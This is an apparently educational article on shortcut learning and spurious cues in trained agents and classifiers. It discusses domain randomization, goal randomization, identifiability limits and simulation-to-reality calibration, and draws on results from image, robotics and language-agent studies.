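Suppose the designers of the room with the flag have fully randomized the wall colour, so it matches the reward side only half the time. They have not noticed a shadow on the floor that falls on the reward side in 95% of training levels. The agent still reads the flag correctly 90% of the time.

An ideal learner can weigh such cues by their log-odds. If a cue is right with probability *p*, its log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives 2.94 for the shadow and 2.20 for the flag. If the cues' errors are independent, the learner adds the log-odds of the cues that point to each side and goes to the side with the larger total. It therefore follows the shadow whenever the shadow and the flag conflict. The agent succeeds in 95% of training levels, but in only 50% of levels where the shadow is unrelated to the reward.

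Before the designers randomized the wall colour, it matched the reward side in every level, so its log-odds were infinite and no other cue, including the shadow, could outweigh it. Moving the shadow to test that agent would not have changed its behaviour. Randomizing the colour reduces its log-odds to zero, and the retrained agent follows the shadow instead. A designer therefore can't rely on the earlier test after retraining.

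The table compares four versions of the training levels. In deployment, neither colour nor shadow is related to the reward.

| Colour matches reward side | Shadow matches reward side | Ideal learner follows | Success in training | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | colour | 100% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | any two cues that agree | 98.8% | 70% |
| 50% | 95% | shadow | 95% | 50% |
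| 50% | 50% | flag | 90% | 90% |

Randomizing the colour in every level gives a worse result here than randomizing it in a tenth of them. With a tenth randomized, the colour still matches the reward side in 95% of levels. Colour and shadow then carry equal weight, so the agent follows the flag whenever they disagree, as they do in half of the deployment levels. But the agent reaches 90% only when the designers also deal with the shadow. If they randomize the shadow in a fraction *q* of levels, it still matches the reward side in 0.95 − 0.45*q* of them. That falls below the flag's 90% once *q* exceeds about 11%. This threshold is lower than the 20% for colour because the shadow was already wrong in some levels.

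### Two misleading cues in one picture

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured a similar effect in image classifiers. Each picture in their UrbanCars dataset shows a car against a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with another object to its right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The network classifies the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the object each match the car type 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25% of pictures.

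A standard network, ResNet-50, was 97.6% accurate on pictures mixed in the same proportions as in training. On pictures where both cues were misleading, its accuracy fell by 69.2 points to 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Li and colleagues then tried four correction methods that use labels for the background, the object or both. The table shows two of them. Subsampling discards pictures until every combination of car type and labelled cue is equally common, which makes the cue independent of the car type, as domain randomization does in a simulator. Domain-independent training keeps all the pictures and fits a separate final classifier for each version of the cue. The last three columns show how many percentage points of accuracy are lost when a cue misleads, with negative numbers for gains.

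| Method | Cue labels used | Accuracy (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6 | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Subsampling | object | 93.1 | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Domain-independent | background | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
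| Domain-independent | object | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Domain-independent | both | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

When a method corrected for one cue, the network relied more on the other. Across all four methods, the loss from the uncorrected cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. Subsampling throws away 90% of the pictures to balance one cue, and the smaller training set may explain part of its increase. But the loss also grew with domain-independent training, which keeps every picture. Correcting for one cue still reduced the loss on pictures where both cues misled.

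With labels for both cues, these two methods nearly or completely closed the joint gap. They also lost accuracy on ordinary pictures, where the cues would have helped. Subsampling lost the most, probably because balancing both cues leaves only about 1% of the pictures.

Another method, which retrains only the network's final layer, did much worse even with both sets of labels, losing 45.2 points when both cues misled. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) offer a possible explanation in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They trained some layers of a network on clean images and others on images with a planted cue, then compared the errors. The early layers mostly learned to encode the cue, while the deeper layers mostly lost information about the intended feature. A new final layer can't recover information the layers below it have lost. If agents behave similarly, training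 with the shadow could also make an agent worse at reading the flag.

### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues planted both cues in UrbanCars, but they also found an unplanted one in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the centre, with the name of a carton factory or a contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which researchers use for testing, has one. ResNet-50 recognized only 48% of those cartons, compared with 76% of validation photographs overall. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network highlighted the watermark.

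When a similar watermark was overlaid on every validation photograph to test the cue, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The rise on cartons is clearer evidence of a shortcut than the overall fall. The average probability the network gave to "carton" increased by only 7.6 points, so most of the lost accuracy probably came from mistakes other than predicting "carton", perhaps because the watermark across the centre hides part of the subject.

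All the models Li and colleagues tested lost accuracy, by 10.7 points on average, although the largest models lost only 3 to 5. CLIP still relied on the watermark despite being trained on far more data, at least hundreds of millions of captioned web images. It was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train it.

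The problem would barely have shown up in the usual test score, which averages over 1,000 classes. Even if the watermark explained the carton class's entire shortfall, it would have lowered that average by only about 0.03 points.

Li and colleagues also retrained the network's final layer on altered photographs, which is the closest equivalent to domain randomization for a fixed set of images. The watermark initially raised carton accuracy by 30 points, and varying the textures or backgrounds increased this to 36. Since ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, the six-point difference is three photographs and could be chance. Adding watermarks to random training images reduced the effect to 14 points, but this required someone to have already found the watermark.

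The paper's own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains one final layer for each kind of alteration and one for unaltered images, all on shared features. Another classifier estimates which alteration a new image most resembles, and the system weights the final layers accordingly. On UrbanCars, the drops in accuracy shrank to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 96.7%. The method doesn't require cue labels for individual pictures, but designers have to know which kinds of cue exist to create the alterations, so it could correct for both wall colour and shadow only if they had noticed the shadow.

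### From pictures to robots

These models are image classifiers, which learn from labelled examples and give one answer per picture. An agent trained by reward takes a series of actions, gathers its own training data and can sometimes move to get a better view, so the sizes of the effects may be quite different. The reasoning about competing cues still applies, because it depends only on how often each cue is right. Robot policies trained on demonstrations are closer to classifiers, because they learn to predict the demonstrator's next action from what the robot observes.

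In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) studied several shortcuts in one real robot. They trained π0.5, a later version of π0, to put a named object into a named container. In the demonstrations, the object that fills the wrist camera's view is usually the right one, because the operator is reaching for it. The arm also always lifts after the gripper closes, because every demonstration succeeds. When Liu and colleagues placed another object near the wrist camera, the trained policy reached for it in 68% of trials. When they made the gripper close on nothing, the arm still lifted in 82% of trials.

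They then added distracting objects to the wrist-camera images used in training, without changing the recorded actions. The robot now went for the wrong object in 36% of trials, but it still lifted an empty gripper in 80%. Unlike in UrbanCars, correcting one shortcut did not strengthen the other, probably because the robot's two shortcuts affect different decisions. In UrbanCars, the background and the object both predict the car type, so either can replace the other, but a conspicuous object near the wrist camera can't replace the closed gripper as a signal to lift.

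Doubling the number of demonstrations raised task success from 42% to 48% but reduced the rate of each of these failures by only two percentage points. Removing the wrist camera cut the rate of reaching for the wrong object to 12%, but task success fell to 26%. Adding recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labelled with what the robot actually did, reduced the rate of lifting with an empty gripper to 44%. When Liu and colleagues combined these recordings with the distracting objects and more detailed instructions, task success reached 84%.

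A policy can learn to rely on a cue that only partly predicts the right action. In an experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. Both motions were equally common in the demonstrations, but each occurred more often with a particular background colour. Against the white background, which usually went with horizontal pulls, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

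Ordinary tests can hide a shortcut. *LangForce* (2026) compares a policy that receives written instructions with one that receives only camera images. Over 24 simulated tasks, the first succeeded 47.8% of the time and the second 44.6%. The rates were close because a policy could usually infer the task from the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes the opposite shortcut, in which the robot responds to the instruction by making a familiar movement or going to a familiar location, and uses the images only to adjust how it does so.

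Adding variety can even create a shortcut. Xing and colleagues increased the number of simulated camera viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, and one model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. On their real robot, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera positions. Success on new combinations rose from 20% to 75%, and the robot stopped relying on the viewpoint. They could design this fix because they knew that viewpoint was the problem. They also showed that policies trained on the much larger Open X-Embodiment collection use shortcuts, but they did not identify the specific cues.

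### Predictivity and ease of extraction

An ideal learner judges a cue only by how well it predicts the reward, but real networks also favour cues that are easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties predictivity and availability. To separate them, they created artificial data with two hidden numbers, *z*<sub>s</sub> for the shortcut and *z*<sub>c</sub> for the intended feature. The sign of each number indicates which of two classes an example probably belongs to. The network receives only the mixture

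**x** = α<sub>s</sub> *z*<sub>s</sub> **w**<sub>s</sub> + α<sub>c</sub> *z*<sub>c</sub> **w**<sub>c</sub>,

where **w**<sub>s</sub> and **w**<sub>c</sub> are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and the factors α set how strongly each feature appears. Raising α<sub>s</sub> makes the shortcut more available without adding any information, so it would not affect an ideal learner.

Hermann and colleagues compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the best possible classifier. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the one that appeared more strongly. When the shortcut appeared 64 times as strongly, networks relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but networks with a single nonlinear layer had it, and deeper networks had more. In a test with pictures of a circle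 and a square whose colours indicated the class, an ordinary image network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was the better guide.

Suppose the shadow matched the reward side in only 85% of levels. Its log-odds would be 1.73, less than the flag's 2.20, so an ideal learner would follow the flag. A network might still follow the shadow if the shadow covered half the floor and the flag took up only a few pixels. Designers may therefore need to randomize a conspicuous feature in more levels than they would for an ideal learner. This is consistent with the results from the maze with the cheese on a dish, where agents learned to pursue the dish more readily when it appeared in six input layers instead of one.

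*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) suggests that in robot data, a background texture can be easier to learn than an object's shape and position, even when shape and position predict the correct action better.

Availability can also change during training. In UrbanCars, the background and the object predict the car type equally well, but ResNet-50 learned the background first. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were close to 71%. A test for shortcuts may therefore give different results depending on when training stops.

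Models can differ in whether they follow the same cue. Gerigk and colleagues tested this with two tasks that had each been paired with a camera position in training. When they swapped the positions, π0 did the task that matched the camera position instead of the one in the instruction in 99% of trials, while SmolVLA never did. In the models they examined, image information in the early layers pushed the planned action towards the task that matched the cue, but SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct it.

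On a real robot, SmolVLA never followed the wrong cue when only the cup's colour was paired with the task in training. But when a blue towel in the background was also paired with one of the tasks, it followed the wrong cue in 27.5% of the trials with switched cues.

For language models, the meaning of a cue matters too. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the web-index tag raised the rate of unnecessary searches by 39 percentage points. Code-like tags on the same factual questions raised it by at most 3.5 points, although they predicted the need for a search just as well. A designer who looked only at correlations in the training data would have rated both kinds of tag equally risky.

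### The yellow gem and the random seed

Chance can also determine which cue an agent learns. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, which suggested that it preferred colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze and found a more specific explanation.

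Ramanauskas and Şimşek first noticed that the agent's choice between line objects and gems had not been quite fair. The game shrinks each image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent receives it, which made line objects invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. The researchers redrew the objects in pure colours, made every maze the same small size and removed dead ends, so that an agent could always reach either object without crossing the other. Each training run now took about 40 minutes of computing time instead of 40 hours.

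They then trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and selects the training mazes. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents still preferred the gem. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others kept choosing the gem. Both groups included agents that navigated the maze efficiently.

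The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it from either. Training doesn't favor one grid over the other. If an agent uses mainly the green grid, a green line looks familiar and a red line may not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds. The agents' preferences between a red and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in their preferences between a yellow gem and a red line.

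Something else must therefore have contributed. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so it may have learned something about shape. But many agents seem to have relied on one colour channel. The original experiment set out to compare colour and shape, and a designer who had listed only those two features would have missed the channel.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If about one agent in 500 behaves this way, an experiment with five agents has roughly a 1% chance of including one.

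Robot policies also vary between training runs. Gerigk and colleagues trained a version of SmolVLA three times on the same demonstrations, without the usual pretraining of the part that produces its actions. It followed the camera position in an average of 17% of the switched trials, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Two runs near 0% and one near 50% would produce these figures. Testing one trained model therefore doesn't establish which cue the next one will follow, even when both are trained on the same data.

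### Why data alone cannot identify the spurious cue

An algorithm cannot find the spurious cue by examining the training data more carefully without further assumptions or information. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this in *ZIN*, and Li and colleagues limit their own method to known kinds of cue partly because of that theorem.

Their example has two cues and a label that takes one of two values. In their experiments, the cues are the shape and the colour of a handwritten digit. Suppose the training data look like this:

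| Which cues match the label | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Shape is right in 75% of examples and colour in 85%. The data come in equal parts from two settings, but nobody has recorded which example came from which. At least two different processes could have produced them:

- **Shape is dependable.** It is right 75% of the time in both settings, while colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
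- **Colour is dependable.** It is right 85% of the time in both settings, while shape is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

Both processes give the same table once the settings are mixed. An algorithm that receives only the mixed data cannot distinguish them, so whichever cue it relies on, it will be wrong in one of the two cases. Collecting more examples only makes the percentages in the table more precise. If someone had recorded the setting of each example, the algorithm could check which cue was equally reliable in both settings.

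Lin and colleagues prove that this holds beyond the example. Whenever data from several settings contain a spurious feature linked to the label, some other process with a different set of dependable features would produce the same data.

Another experiment tested existing methods on two datasets of digit images, one where shape was the dependable cue and one where colour was. In the test images, the spurious cue was right only 10% of the time.

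| Method | Accuracy when shape is dependable | Accuracy when colour is dependable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Method that guesses the settings (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Method that is given the settings (IRM) | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on an assumption about which feature was spurious, and that assumption was wrong in the other dataset. Someone who tested it only where shape was dependable, as in a common benchmark, might conclude that it can find spurious cues unaided. Such methods can still be useful despite the theorem, because many shortcuts may well be easier to learn than the intended feature, and a method that assumes this will work when it is true. But the training data can't confirm that it is true in a particular case.

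When designers randomize the wall colour, they express the judgment that colour should not matter, which is the kind of information the theorem requires. They supply no such information about the shadow, and the training data even favour relying on it, because the shadow predicts the reward side more reliably than the agent's reading of the flag does.

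## Measures that do not require naming the hidden feature

Lin and colleagues proved that training data alone cannot reveal which cue is spurious, so designers need information from elsewhere, but they do not always have to name the cue. For example, they control where the goal goes and can measure the real world. They can also disturb the simulation in ways that represent no particular feature, or check whether training on some kinds of variation prepares an agent for others.

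### Randomizing the goal

In the room with the flag, the designers have so far left the reward where the template puts it and randomized its surroundings. They could instead finish the whole room first and then flip a coin to decide which side gets the reward. Let *W* stand for everything in the room before the flip, including features nobody has thought of. The coin does not depend on *W*, so

*p*(left | *W*) = *p*(left) = 1/2.

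No feature in *W*, alone or in combination with others, now predicts the reward side. In the simulated kitchens, the program would place the windows first and then draw a position for the sink. The windows would no longer predict the reward, even if nobody had noticed that they did before.

Medical researchers rely on the same principle when they decide by chance which patients get a new drug. *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* credits the statistician Ronald Fisher with pioneering this use of chance in the first half of the 20th century. Some trials instead use minimisation, which assigns each new patient to whichever group keeps a list of factors most evenly balanced between the groups. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* describes an aspirin trial whose list included age, sex, the operating surgeon and the number of affected coronary arteries. Like ordinary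 domain randomization, minimisation deals only with the factors on the list.

*Use of randomisation in clinical trials* cautions that random allocation does not guarantee balanced groups, although any imbalance is due to chance. The same applies to a fixed set of training rooms. Suppose there are 100 rooms with 1,000 unrelated features, each of which points left or right at random. A typical feature will match the reward side in about 50 rooms, but the best-matching one will do so in about 66, and an agent could learn to rely on that feature. With 100,000 rooms, the best-matching feature matches in only about 50.5%. A simulator can easily produce that many rooms, although few trials can recruit that many patients.

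Randomizing the goal's position does not help with features that the position itself affects. One example is the shadow that falls on the reward side in 95% of rooms. If a wardrobe casts it, and the template tends to put the reward near the wardrobe, choosing the reward's side by coin flip after the wardrobe is in place breaks the link. If the box that holds the reward casts the shadow, the shadow moves with the box and remains just as good a cue. The same is true of a path that the program clears to the goal, or of tiles that it lays around the sink. Medical trials have a similar problem. Patients who know they are getting the new drug may behave differently, so many trials conceal who gets which treatment.

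Designers can also restore a link by discarding rooms. Suppose each room has a large cupboard on one side, and the program discards any room where the cupboard blocks the reward. Even though the coin is fair, the reward in every remaining room is on the side without the cupboard. This is selection bias, which *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials* represents with a separate node in its causal diagrams. To avoid it, the program can check both sides before it flips the coin and discard the room if either is unreachable, so that the check cannot depend on where the reward ends up.

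A designer can find many of the features that depend on the goal's position without guessing what they are. The program builds the same room twice, once with the goal on each side, and compares the two images. Any difference is either the goal itself or something that depends on its position. The program must draw the goal's position from a separate sequence of random numbers. Otherwise, moving the goal may change every later draw and produce a completely different room.

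The method also requires a goal that designers can assign freely. They can put a simulated sink anywhere, but they cannot randomly choose whether an existing photograph shows a cow or a camel. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a mathematics problem needs a Python interpreter whatever the designers sample at random. Even when designers can assign the goal, they have to move it far enough, as the cheese experiments showed.

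Akkaya and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a block to a target orientation. Each time it succeeded, the program drew a new target at random, requiring only that one face point straight up. No fixed flaw in the simulated fingers could therefore predict which orientation would earn the next reward. The goals for the Rubik's cube depended partly on the cube's state. If the cube was aligned, the goal was a quarter turn of the top face half the time and a flip otherwise. If it was not aligned, the goal was always to flip the cube and straighten its faces. This link was probably harmless, because the policy received each goal as an input and did not have to infer it.

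### Untrained networks that disturb the simulation

Randomizing the goal does nothing about errors in the simulated physics. To cover physical effects missing from the simulator, Akkaya and colleagues used small neural networks with random weights, which they never trained. At the start of each episode, the program creates a new network and keeps its weights fixed until the episode ends. The network receives the positions of the fingertips and the position, orientation and face angles of the cube. It outputs a command for every joint, which the program mixes with the policy's own command:

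*a* = (1 − α) *a*<sub>policy</sub> + α *a*<sub>network</sub>.

For example, suppose α is 0.1. If the policy's action would bend a joint by 5° and the network's would straighten it by 10°, the simulated joint bends by 3.5°. The network can also push and twist each of the cube's 26 small bodies. The program scales these forces by each body's mass and inertia, then by an overall strength β. ADR adjusts α and β during training, and the program can draw them separately for each joint and body, so that some are disturbed more than others.

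Unlike random jitter, the network's disturbances are the same each time a situation recurs within an episode. Many real faults are similarly consistent. A worn joint, for example, tends to stick at the same angle. A policy with memory can therefore learn during the episode how this particular hand misbehaves, but it cannot learn one permanent correction, because the next episode uses a different network.

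Akkaya and colleagues also tried purely random pushes and networks trained to make the policy fail. When they moved policies from one simulated environment to another, the untrained networks worked best. The researchers suggest that a trained network is a stronger but less varied opponent, and that variety is what helps transfer. They give no figures for this comparison and did not report a test on the real hand with and without the disturbances, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

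In theory, there is reason to expect some benefit from adding a random function of the robot's situation. Cha and colleagues showed that changing the listed parameters can produce only some of the torque patterns that separate a real robot from a simulated one, and a random function can produce others. But the function changes only how the world responds to the robot. In the simulated kitchens, it would push the wheels and the gripper off course, which would train the robot to carry cups to the window more reliably.

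### Why noise does not remove a correlation

Noise in what the agent observes might seem a better remedy for misleading cues. Akkaya and colleagues changed each measurement *o*<sub>0</sub> that the policy received to

*o* = *o*<sub>0</sub> *n*<sub>0</sub> + *n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>.

The program draws the factor *n*<sub>0</sub>, usually close to 1, and the offset *n*<sub>1</sub> once per episode to imitate a badly calibrated sensor. It redraws *n*<sub>2</sub> at every step to imitate jitter. The noise prepares the policy for imprecise sensors, but it does not break the link between a cue and the reward.

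Return to the room where the shadow matches the reward side 95% of the time and the agent's reading of the flag matches it 90% of the time. Suppose noise now makes the agent mistake left for right with an additional probability *e*, for both cues alike. A cue that used to be right with probability *p* is now right with probability

*p*′ = 1/2 + (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − 1/2).

Both cues move towards 50% by the same proportion, so the better one stays ahead.

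| Additional misreadings (*e*) | Shadow is right | Flag is right | Ideal learner follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 90% | shadow |
| 10% | 86% | 82% | shadow |
| 25% | 72.5% | 70% | shadow |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | neither |

The noise makes the agent worse in training and leaves it just as dependent on the shadow. If the noise affected only the shadow, an *e* of about 6% would be enough to make the flag the better cue, but the designers would have to know about the shadow to restrict the noise to it.

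Noise can still change which cue an agent learns if it happens to affect one more than the other. Blurring an image hides a faint watermark more than a large carton, but it might equally hide a small flag more than a large shadow. Jitter also does little against a cue that stays in view, such as a window that is in the same place for the whole episode, because an agent with memory can average its observations. Averaging 100 of them cuts the error from independent jitter to a tenth.

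### Irrelevant text for language-model agents

Another approach is to vary the training world broadly and hope the benefit extends beyond the features varied. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried this with language-model agents that read text descriptions of their surroundings. They used four environments: an online shop (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), household tasks (ALFWorld) and laboratory tasks (SciWorld). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in the others.

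Half of the training episodes contained extra text unrelated to the task. A household description might mention that the wall is blue or that a monitor shows a page from an online shop. The goals, available actions and rewards stayed the same.

They ran the experiment from two starting models, one with a little reward training in WebShop and one that had first learned from examples, including expert demonstrations. The table gives average success rates in the environments the agent did not train in. The averages include SciWorld only for the second starting model, because the first almost never succeeded there.

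| Starting model | Trained in | Before training | After training | After training with irrelevant text | Relative gain from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief reward training | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Brief reward training | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% | 22% |
| Brief reward training | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% | 30% |
| Examples | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 7% |
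| Examples | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% | 33% |
| Examples | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% | 6% |

The gains in the last column are calculated from the success rates that Liu and colleagues report. For the first starting model, they give larger gains of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, which do not match their own success rates.

Training in one environment made the agents worse in the others, and the irrelevant text reduced this loss without eliminating it. Across 15 combinations of starting model, training environment and test environment, adding the text raised success in 11, lowered it in 3 and left it unchanged in 1. Success in the training environment fell by at most 4 percentage points and often rose slightly. Liu and colleagues warn that too much irrelevant text makes a task too hard to learn, and they recommend adding more until success in training drops noticeably.

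The researchers believe the extra text forces the agent to pick out what matters and rely less on patterns peculiar to one environment. They did not identify any such pattern, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents stopped using a particular shortcut. The added text does not break existing correlations, but it might weaken some that depend on layout, for instance if the useful item always appeared in the third line of the description.

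The four environments also differed in how well training carried over, and realism did not explain the differences. The second starting model kept more of its ability elsewhere after training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, than after training on the realistic household tasks. Sokoban's descriptions were about twice as long, and its tasks took slightly more steps. Liu and colleagues suspect that long descriptions and hard planning both help, but they call this evidence indicative because they compared only four environments.

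### Withholding a class of variation

To estimate how well broad variation prepares an agent for features that training did not vary, a designer can hold one whole class of features fixed during training and vary it in testing. Withholding only some values of a feature would be too easy a test, because an agent trained under a thousand lighting conditions will probably cope with one more. Success on that test would be little evidence that the agent can cope with moved furniture. The designer can repeat the test for each class, then train the final agent with all of them varied.

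*AgentRobustBench* ran this kind of test on agents that call software tools. It used 16 of its 22 types of problem to train a model with 3 billion parameters. These 16 were typing errors and rewordings, confusing extra tools, and misleading tool names or descriptions. The six withheld types were runtime errors, such as timeouts, refused logins and garbled replies. In the test, the agent's first tool call returned one of these errors, and the agent had to recover.

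| Model | Accuracy without problems | Accuracy after a runtime error | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Trained on 16 types of problem | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

The gap for runtime errors shrank by 8.4 points, or about 27%, although the agent had never trained on them. The agent had trained on misleading tool names and descriptions, where the gap shrank by about 26%, and on confusing extra tools, where it did not shrink. Whether the agent had trained on a feature therefore did not determine whether the gap for that feature shrank.

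The failures suggest why the training carried over. After an error, the model trained on clean examples gave up without another tool call in 380 of 1,194 tests. The other model gave up in about 240, but made about 462 wrong calls, compared with 428 for the first. It had apparently become more persistent, which helps with many kinds of error. But persistence has limits, and in a separate test, recovery from timeouts fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when the timeout could recur up to three times.

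A second experiment withheld the misleading names and descriptions from training instead. A model trained on clean examples was right in 18.8% of these cases. Training on typing errors, rewordings and confusing tools raised this to 23.0%, and training on a set of the same size that included the withheld class raised it to 30.3%. Training on the other classes gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including the withheld class.

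These experiments measured whether agents could still do the task, not which cues they relied on. A general habit such as trying again can carry over to new errors, but there is no obvious habit that helps when a misleading cue predicts the reward in every training episode. A robot that has learned to take cups to the window will keep doing so even if it becomes more persistent.

The withheld classes may also be easier than truly unknown ones. *AgentRobustBench* links each type of problem to a software bug report or a published study, so somebody had already noticed it. It also identifies eight further kinds of failure but does not include them, among them tools that return plausible but false data and tools that report success without doing anything. Some shortcuts would never prompt a bug report. Yang and colleagues' agents, for example, ran needless web searches on mathematics problems,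 but their accuracy barely changed.

Training on a broad range of problems can also backfire if too many appear at once. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with vague or inconsistent users and unreliable tools. They limited these problems to half of the training episodes and added harder ones only when the agent did almost as well with the current ones as without them. The table gives their smaller model's average success rates on food-delivery tasks.

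| Training | Test with problems | Test without problems |
|---|---|---|
| No problems | 16.0% | 21.3% |
| Problems in up to half of episodes | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Problems in every episode | 13.3% | 14.8% |

The moderate version improved results mainly when the test also included problems. That test contained the same broad kinds of problem as the training, so it does not show how the agent would handle a kind missing from both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive.

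### Measuring where the simulator is wrong

More testing in simulation cannot reveal an error that every simulated world shares. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, show that a policy trained on a limited sample of *n* simulated worlds looks better, on average, than it really is. It exploits the peculiarities of the sample, much as a student may learn the answers to old exam questions. They estimate how far a policy π falls short by drawing new worlds and calculating

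*Ĝ*<sub>*n*</sub>(π) = max<sub>π′</sub> *Ĵ*<sub>*n*</sub>(π′) − *Ĵ*<sub>*n*</sub>(π),

where *Ĵ*<sub>*n*</sub> is the average reward in the new worlds. If a policy trained specifically for those worlds does much better than π, training should continue. The method needs no real data, and it produced policies that worked directly on two real balancing machines. But it compares simulated worlds only with each other. If every new kitchen has its window over the sink, the robot that follows the window does as well as possible there and the estimated shortfall is zero.

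Akkaya and colleagues found a shared error by comparing their simulated hand with the real one. They sent the same series of commands to both hands, which were empty, and recorded the joint positions, which visibly differed. In each finger except the thumb, a single mechanism moves the two joints nearest the tip. In the simulator, each command bent both joints by about the same amount. On the real hand, how much each joint moved depended on its current position, and the joint nearer the palm bent first, as in a human finger.

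Changing the existing parameters could not reproduce this order. The researchers therefore added a tendon and two pulleys to each simulated finger, modelled on those in the real hand. They then adjusted damping, tendon stiffness, motor strength and similar parameters until the simulated joint positions matched the recordings as closely as possible.

To measure the effect, they trained one policy in the old simulator and one in the new, using a simplified Rubik's cube with only two movable parts. Each policy had ten trials on the real hand.

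| Simulator used in training | Mean face rotations | Median | Steps per rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 | 5.0 | 321 |
| New tendons and recalibrated parameters | 14.3 | 15.5 | 253 |

If the spreads that Akkaya and colleagues report are standard deviations, the difference between the means is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few trials. They made both changes at once, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the tendons and how much from the recalibration.

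Nobody had to suspect the tendons before making the recordings. The mismatch showed that something was wrong, and the engineers then looked for the cause. Comparing training photographs with validation photographs also reveals the carton watermark in ImageNet. But a comparison can reveal differences only in what it measures. The hand was empty during the recordings, so they could not expose errors in how the simulator modelled the fingers' contact with a cube. To discover the problem with the window, the household robot company would have to compare the layouts of real and simulated kitchens, not only wheel speeds and gripper forces.

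### Selecting policies and ranges with real data

Leibovich and colleagues trained 60 policies to pick up a small cube, using 20 versions of visual randomization with three random seeds each. In 49 attempts per policy on a real robot, success rates ranged from 0% to 92%. Testing each policy took over an hour, so they looked for a way to rank the policies using only a small set of real images.

Their method gives each policy two scores:

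1. The simulation score is the policy's performance in simulated scenes that it has not trained on.
2. For the familiarity score, the program records the activity in one layer of the policy's network while the policy runs in its own training scenes, and fits a probability distribution to it. It then feeds real images into the network and calculates how likely the resulting activity is under that distribution.

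The program rescales each score to run from 0 to 1 across all the policies, then multiplies the two. A policy with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.18, while one with 0.6 and 0.6 gets 0.36. The real images came from a scripted arm picking up the cube, and the same 100 were used for every policy.

Leibovich and colleagues tried 225 variations of this method, with different network layers, probability distributions, simulated tests and measures of success. In 87% of them, the combined score ranked the policies more accurately than simulation alone. All the variations used the same 60 policies and the same task, so this is much weaker evidence than 225 separate experiments. Adding real images improved the ranking by 53% on average when the simulated test scenes were not randomized, but by only 5% when they were heavily randomized.

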